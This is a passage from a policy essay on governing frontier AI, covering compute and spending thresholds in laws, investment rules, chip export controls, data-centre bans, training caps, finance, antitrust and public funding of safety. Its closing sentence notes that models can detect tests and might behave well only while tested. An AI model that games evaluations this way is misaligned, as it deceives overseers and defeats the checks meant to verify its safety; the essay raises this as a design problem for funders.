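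One objection is that a company could split its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that so few companies spend this much that the trick would be obvious. The New York and Illinois laws define a "person" to include a group acting together, which supports their reply.

Accounting may be a harder problem. The law would have to specify how a company such as Anthropic, which uses one pool of chips for research and customers, should divide the cost, and when a chip purchase counts as spending. A developer that pays $3 billion in cash for research chips and expects them to last five years might record only $600 million a year, which is below the $1 billion limit.

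The more serious objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies that spend far less. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this but argue that the largest developers would still need special rules, because the newest dangers would probably appear at those companies first. They admit they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier.

### Which dangers each trigger covers

| Trigger | Dangers it covers best | Dangers it leaves out |
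|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Unexpected skills in the largest general models | Small, distilled and specialised models, and large inference budgets |
| Training cost | Unexpected skills from the most expensive runs | The same ones, and older capabilities sooner |
| Company revenue | Failures of models with many paying customers | Rich start-ups with few sales, and small open-weight developers |
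| Research spending | Theft, sabotage and unreleased models at the largest developers | Companies that catch up cheaply, and people who adapt published models |

These triggers suit cases like Mythos Preview, whose hacking skill was unplanned. Its developer has billions of dollars in revenue and research spending, so all four triggers would almost certainly apply.

Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, is a much harder case. In the first half of 2025, its revenue was far below $500 million a year, and its spending on research compute was far below $1 billion a year. Both may have grown a great deal since. But at that size, neither the revenue trigger nor the spending trigger would have applied to Z.ai, even though its next models came within months of the frontier in hacking.

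Evo 2, the DNA model, used less than a quarter of the EU's compute threshold, and the whole project probably cost far less than any of the dollar limits. None of the limits would apply to a similar project that left dangerous data in, unless a larger company ran it. The state laws also largely don't cover dangers from government projects, because their definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

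### Whether lawmakers can keep the limits up to date

Defenders of compute thresholds see them as a first filter. Supporters of SB 1047 mostly accepted that 10²⁶ FLOP was a rough proxy, meant to select the generation of models after GPT-4 for closer scrutiny. On this view, the threshold only has to cover the models most likely to bring new risks, and other rules can deal with older ones. California's legislature made the same distinction in SB 53, writing that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

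The EU has the most flexible system. The Commission must amend its threshold as technology develops, and it can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The European Union's *Annex XIII* (2024) lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the training data and the estimated cost of training. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk.

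The Commission has been slow to use this flexibility. In an internal note from early 2026, it made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for the year but put aside work on the systemic-risk criteria, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Those criteria matter most for small models. By April the Commission had still not committed to a new threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to set one.

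California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. SB 53 took effect almost a year after it was introduced. At that speed, a change recommended in January 2027 would take effect in January 2028, two years after the original threshold did. By then, a capability that required 10²⁶ FLOP in January 2026 would require about 1.1 × 10²⁵ if efficiency triples each year, or 2.8 × 10²⁴ if it rises sixfold each year.

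Lawmakers also have to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold. California wants its definition to follow the frontier, which means raising the threshold. If it rose to 10²⁷ FLOP in 2028, a new model trained with 9 × 10²⁶ would be exempt, although it could be as capable as one that would have needed 8 × 10²⁷ two years earlier. Raising the threshold makes sense if the main concern is new and poorly understood behaviour at the frontier, but less sense if the concern is help with biological weapons, which is no less dangerous when the model is two years behind.

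To keep covering a fixed capability, lawmakers would have to lower the threshold instead. With efficiency tripling each year, the threshold would have to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP in just over four years. A training run of that size costs about $1 million today and would cost less by then, so the law would reach many universities and small companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that strict limits on using or possessing models would work without close international cooperation if dangerous capabilities become that cheap. They favour heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, probably with the help of frontier models.

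## Restricting and redirecting AI investment

Compute thresholds apply to developers that already have the money and chips for a large training run. Governments can also act earlier by limiting who may invest in a developer, which chips it can use and where anyone may build a data centre. Lenders and shareholders can set their own conditions, and public money can pay for capabilities that companies neglect.

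### American money in Chinese AI

Since January 2025, American investors have had to find out what a Chinese AI company is building before they put money into it. The US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024) bans some investments and requires investors to report others. It covers stakes in private companies, joint ventures, and loans that give the lender a share of profits or a seat on the board. In October 2026 the Treasury proposed a much stricter version.

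| What the Chinese company develops | Current rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained with up to 10²³ FLOP, for ordinary uses | Allowed | Banned |
| A model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP | Allowed, but investors must report it | Banned |
| A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP | Banned | Banned |
| A model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, mainly on biological sequences | Banned | Banned |
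| Any AI system meant for military use or mass surveillance | Banned | Banned |

If a dollar buys 10¹⁸ FLOP, a training run at the reporting threshold costs about $100,000, and one at the threshold for the general ban costs about $10 million. Because of the lower limit for biology, American investors could not fund a Chinese company that built a model similar to Evo 2, which took more than twice that much compute.

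Investors reported only about 100 deals in the first 21 months of the US outbound investment programme, according to US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2025 and extended it beyond China to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, according to Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026). The Treasury's proposal to implement that law would drop the compute thresholds because "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold is currently sufficient to distinguish advanced models", a explanation quoted in Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026). The proposal would also count a company that builds a product on someone else's model as a developer, so the ban would probably reach most Chinese companies that sell anything with AI in it.

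The proposal keeps an exception for publicly traded shares. The ban would therefore mostly affect venture funding and other private investment, as National Law Review's *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026) points out. American funds could still buy shares in a listed Chinese developer, and their demand would help it sell new shares at a good price.

Start-ups would lose advice and contacts as well as cash, and the Treasury designed the programme with both in mind. The cash is easier to replace: MiniMax's total expenses in the first nine months of 2025 were $314 million, which Chinese investors could supply, though with fewer bidders the founders might have to give up a larger share of the company. The rule probably makes Chinese AI somewhat more expensive to finance without determining which capabilities Chinese companies build.

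### Chips and rented computing power

Export controls limit what a developer can buy, whoever its investors are. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it extended the restrictions to Chinese companies' operations in other countries. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) reports that BIS reaffirmed this extension in May 2026. BIS has also loosened the controls at times. In January 2026, it stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 and began reviewing applications case by case, according to Baker McKenzie.

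Chinese developers could still rent chips abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips. Data centres there bought the chips legally, and Chinese companies used them over the internet.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this trade. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* puts the limit at roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres that share work as a single system count as one. An operator that bought its chips for other customers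 also needs a licence before it exceeds this limit for Chinese companies. Operators that already exceed it have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

Developers could still train a fairly capable model within the limit. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on a chip with similar arithmetic speed, so 750 chips could repeat it in about five months. That many chips could not train a model near today's frontier in any reasonable time.

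The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had told companies its export regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service. BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. It now says its 2023 rule already covered such services.

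### What the controls have done to Chinese developers

Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, rents most of its training compute and prefers foreign suppliers. According to a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, unnamed sources said Moonshot expects the gap between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. In that case, its next flagship, Kimi K4, might come out around mid-2027. The sources said Chinese data centres could not make up the shortfall. Moonshot has reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia and is looking for capacity in Europe, where the same rule applies.

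Suppose each Moonshot model is four months behind the best closed model when it comes out. Just before its next release, Moonshot would be ten months behind if it releases a model every six months, and 16 months behind if it releases one every year. Users of open-weight models would notice this delay less if another developer released a good one in the meantime.

It is hard to tell how much chip controls contributed to the delays, because American companies also became better at stopping distillation from their models in 2026. Z.ai missed its planned November release date for GLM-5.5, which one of Reuters' sources attributed partly to these safeguards. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that safeguards against distillation affect the next updates to existing models, while limits on rented chips affect the large initial training runs behind new flagship models.

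Efficiency can make up for some of the missing chips, as DeepSeek showed with V3. Z.ai says that GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, performs as well as models three or four times that size. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models, and Liu (2026) reported in *What is China’s Kimi K3 and why is the US so rattled* that the model had renewed doubts about whether export controls worked. But Moonshot trained its models while it could still rent chips abroad, so K3 is weak evidence about what the new rule will achieve.

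A shortage of chips also makes it hard to serve customers. Moonshot ran out of capacity and had to stop taking new subscribers within two days of K3's launch. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* argues that this shortage helps explain why Chinese developers publish their models' weights, since companies elsewhere can then run the models on chips that the developers can't buy. Export controls slow Chinese developers down, but if this argument is right, they also have the side effect of encouraging those developers to release models that nobody can recall and whose safeguards others can cheaply remove.

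Some chips meant for Chinese customers are now unused. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* cites a Bloomberg report of spare computing capacity in Asia and estimates that the gap between Chinese and American models could widen from between three and six months to about nine months. The longer-term effect depends on how well Chinese chips perform. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that 2027 would be critical for showing whether systems built on Huawei's processors can sustain long training runs. If they can, Chinese developers will depend less on American suppliers, and later export controls will have less effect.

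### Bans on new data centres

American opponents of data centres mostly object to their electricity and water use, noise and effect on power bills, but bans on construction would also limit compute. American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026) reports that hundreds of municipalities have banned data centres. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) found that about 11% of state data-centre bills in the 2026 legislative sessions offered builders new or larger incentives, down from 32% in an earlier set.

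New Mexico's governor-elect, Deb Haaland, has promised to pause large data-centre projects by executive order on her first day in office, and legislators are discussing a pause that could last 18 months, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). Texas matters far more because SemiAnalysis expects it to provide nearly 30% of the American data-centre capacity that opens in 2028. Its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, promised during her campaign to stop approving new projects, according to The Insider's *После выборов регулирование дата-центров в США стало политикой штатов*.

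A ban in one state moves some projects to another, and a national ban could move them abroad. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026 is meant to prevent this. According to *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (Heffernan, 2026), an article hostile to the bill, it would stop the construction or upgrading of AI data centres above 20 megawatts. That is enough power for about $700 million of chips at the price in Anthropic's TPU deal. The bill would also ban exports of AI hardware to countries without similar laws. The freeze would end only after Congress had passed several other laws, including one requiring federal approval of AI products before release.

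Leading House Democrats called for a national moratorium in November, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Their party will control both chambers from January, but President Trump, who wants to open public land to data centres, would probably veto a moratorium.

Because of long construction times, a freeze that began in 2027 would mainly reduce the compute that comes online from 2028. Companies with large existing sites would gain an advantage over newcomers.

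A freeze on data center construction would also do little to steer companies away from dangerous capabilities. A developer that is short of chips cuts its least profitable projects first, as OpenAI did with Sora. Programming would be among the last projects cut, and models that get better at programming also get better at hacking. Turner Lee and West (2026) argue more broadly in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* that a ban on building does not replace rules for the companies themselves.

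### Caps on training runs

Some proposals would limit the size of a training run directly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a worldwide cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, an amount of compute that costs about $1 million. A bill in the US Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would pause the training and modification of any model that took at least 10²⁵ FLOP until a new federal department had written safety rules. Neither chamber has held a hearing on the bill.

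Like a fixed threshold, a fixed cap becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. The treaty proposal assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a capability that now needs 100 times the cap would fit under it in 4.2 years. The proposal therefore also bans some research on algorithms, though this research would be much harder to monitor than large data centres.

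Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that caps may work better than this calculation suggests. If most past efficiency gains depended on growing training runs, a cap on compute would also hold back much of the progress in algorithms. The LSTM experiments at MIT imply that efficiency doubled about every seven months while compute grew, but would have doubled only about every 13 months at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. At that rate, a hundredfold gain would take about 7.2 years, so there would be less need for a treaty to ban research.

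The same reasoning suggests that limits on research are weak while compute keeps growing. *AI 2040*, a proposal Forethought discusses, would slow algorithmic progress but let the largest training runs grow from 10²⁶ FLOP now to 10³² in 2035. Forethought doubts that this is possible, because larger runs make the best methods easier to notice. For example, if nobody had invented the transformer until 2026, even a badly built one might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100 at today's scale, and researchers would very probably notice.

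This is a good reason to prefer limits on compute to limits on ideas, but it does not show that a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would hold for seven years. The 13-month figure is for runs a million times smaller than that cap. The MIT team estimated that the transformer's advantage was already 846-fold at 2 × 10²³ FLOP, so a future discovery of the same kind could deliver most of its benefit within the treaty's limit.

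Forethought also acknowledges there is little evidence on whether gains from reinforcement learning depend on scale. METR found that extra compute did not account for the recent speed-up at Anthropic, which suggests some important progress could continue under a cap. Developers could also stay under the cap by distilling existing larger models.

### Unused chips and a sudden jump

Another objection is that a cap could make later progress more abrupt. Suppose a treaty holds the size of training runs constant for three years while the world's stock of compute keeps tripling each year. When the treaty ends or collapses, a developer with the same share of the world's chips could start a run 27 times as large as before. At nine ECI points for each tenfold increase in compute, its next model would gain about 13 points from the extra compute alone. Without the treaty, developers would have made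 the same gain in smaller steps, giving everyone else time to respond to each one. After the treaty, researchers could also try methods that had been useless at the smaller scale.

The size of this jump depends on why people keep buying chips. Nobody would buy them just to hold until a treaty ends, since chips that keep 72% of their value each year are worth only 37% of their price after three years. But companies would still buy chips to run models for customers, and could later switch many of them to training. A treaty that capped training but not inference would therefore lead to the largest reserve of chips.

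Limits on capital or construction would leave a smaller stock of unused computing power when they ended, because the chips and buildings would not exist. Chip designs would still improve. If computing power per dollar grew 1.49-fold a year, a dollar would buy 3.3 times as much after three years, but developers would need time to build with the improved chips. A treaty could also raise its cap gradually at the end instead of removing it all at once, if the countries involved were still willing to follow it.

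### Lenders, insurers and shareholders

AI companies need so much outside money that investors and lenders could in principle demand safety measures. For example, a lender could require independent tests before releasing each stage of a loan. So far, lenders seem to have protected only their own repayment. In the loans behind Anthropic's chips and data centres, the terms that Epoch AI describes concern rent, delivery of equipment and what happens after a default, not what the models can do.

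Lenders would lose money if a disaster led a government to shut Anthropic down, but they could also lose money if caution about a new model cut the company's revenue. Broadcom guarantees most of the chip loans, so it would have more reason than most to insist on outside testing, but it also earns money every time Anthropic orders more chips.

Anthropic's commitments to its suppliers also make caution expensive, because a decision to hold back a model would not reduce the bill.

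The clearest case of funding with a safety purpose dates from 2017, when the grant-maker Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI, then a non-profit, $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, and the grant-maker said it expected the main benefit to come from influence over OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. The money was important to OpenAI at the time. In the third quarter of 2026, however, Anthropic spent $30 million on compute and infrastructure about every seven hours, so a funder would now need billions of dollars to get comparable attention.

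Insurers could influence developers' choices in more detail. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage that it would have to pay for, and better testing would halve that chance. The testing would reduce the expected loss by $10 million a year, so an insurer could cut the premium by up to that amount for developers that do it. This works only if courts make developers pay for the damage. It also fails for the worst disasters, because no insurer could cover the losses and bankruptcy would cap the insurer's own loss.

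Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 could make it more cautious or less. It now has to publish audited accounts and warn investors about serious risks, and shareholders can sue if its statements about safety are misleading. The $105 billion it raised would also help it survive a delayed release. But investors now see its revenue every quarter, and its share price would immediately reflect their reaction to a delay. Shareholders that are also its suppliers, such as Google and Nvidia, gain when it expands.

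Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. This gives them legal discretion to withhold a model but does not require them to do so in any particular case.

Shareholders can obstruct a company's plans to raise money, as they did at Meta, but that dispute was about voting rights. Investors in Alphabet and Amazon have mostly worried about the cost of AI, so shareholders may slow the growth of compute without asking companies to use it differently.

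### When competitors agree to slow down

If only one company delays a dangerous model, it may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. An agreement among the leading companies to delay such models would solve this problem, but competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow exemption so companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

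The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about this for its *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most who answered opposed a formal exemption but wanted regulators to explain what companies may do. Such guidance could probably protect companies that share test methods or warn each other about a new danger. It is less likely to protect an agreement to postpone products, which would also keep prices up. Lenders that agreed with each other to refuse money to careless developers might also face an antitrust lawsuit.

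A legal limit on training or construction avoids most of this problem, because each company obeys the government instead of making a deal with its rivals. The lawsuit therefore strengthens the case for public rules over voluntary restraint even if the subscribers lose, because fear of a long trial may be enough to discourage companies from talking to each other.

### Paying for what the market leaves out

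Governments and charities can also change the order in which capabilities arrive by paying for the useful ones. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a version of this called differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones.

The most immediate use for such money is defending against hacking. Project Glasswing gave some defenders a head start, but many hospitals and volunteer software projects lack the staff to act on the flaws a model finds. Even at curl, people had to check five reports to find one minor flaw. Public money may therefore do more good paying people to check and repair software than buying more searches for flaws.

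Safety research is well suited to public funding because every developer can use a published method, so whoever pays for the research gets little of the benefit. The research is no longer cheap. A public laboratory of 100 researchers who each used $2,400 of AI agents a day, the median at OpenAI in October 2026, would spend $60 million a year on agents alone. The laboratory would also need access to the strongest models, which only their developers can grant.

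Some safety research also speeds up AI development in general. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make models follow people's intentions, and the method helped turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people use. A funder that wants to favour safety has to judge whether a method mainly reduces danger or mainly makes a model easier to sell, which may be unclear until long after the grant.

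Useful capabilities with few buyers are a simpler case. In the earlier example, the 20,000 members of a profession would each use a new skill once a week, at a margin of $10 per use. The skill would earn $20.8 million in the two years before a newer model replaced it, too little to repay a $46.5 million training set. A government could make an advance purchase commitment, a promise to pay for the product if someone builds it. An extra $12.40 per use over those two years would cover the $25.7 million shortfall. If the project had only an even chance of success, the government would have to promise about $72 million, because the developer would bear the whole loss from a failure.

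In 2009, five countries and the Gates Foundation used this method for vaccines, committing $1.5 billion to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Manufacturers expanded production, and the vaccines reached many millions of children. But companies had already developed most of the science, so the programme is better evidence that a promise to buy can increase supply than that it can lead to an invention.

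The buyer also has to define success before work starts. That is feasible for a tool that reads a particular kind of medical scan, because doctors can compare its answers with later diagnoses. It would be much harder for a safe general model, because models can increasingly detect tests, and a developer could earn the payment with one that behaves well only during the test.
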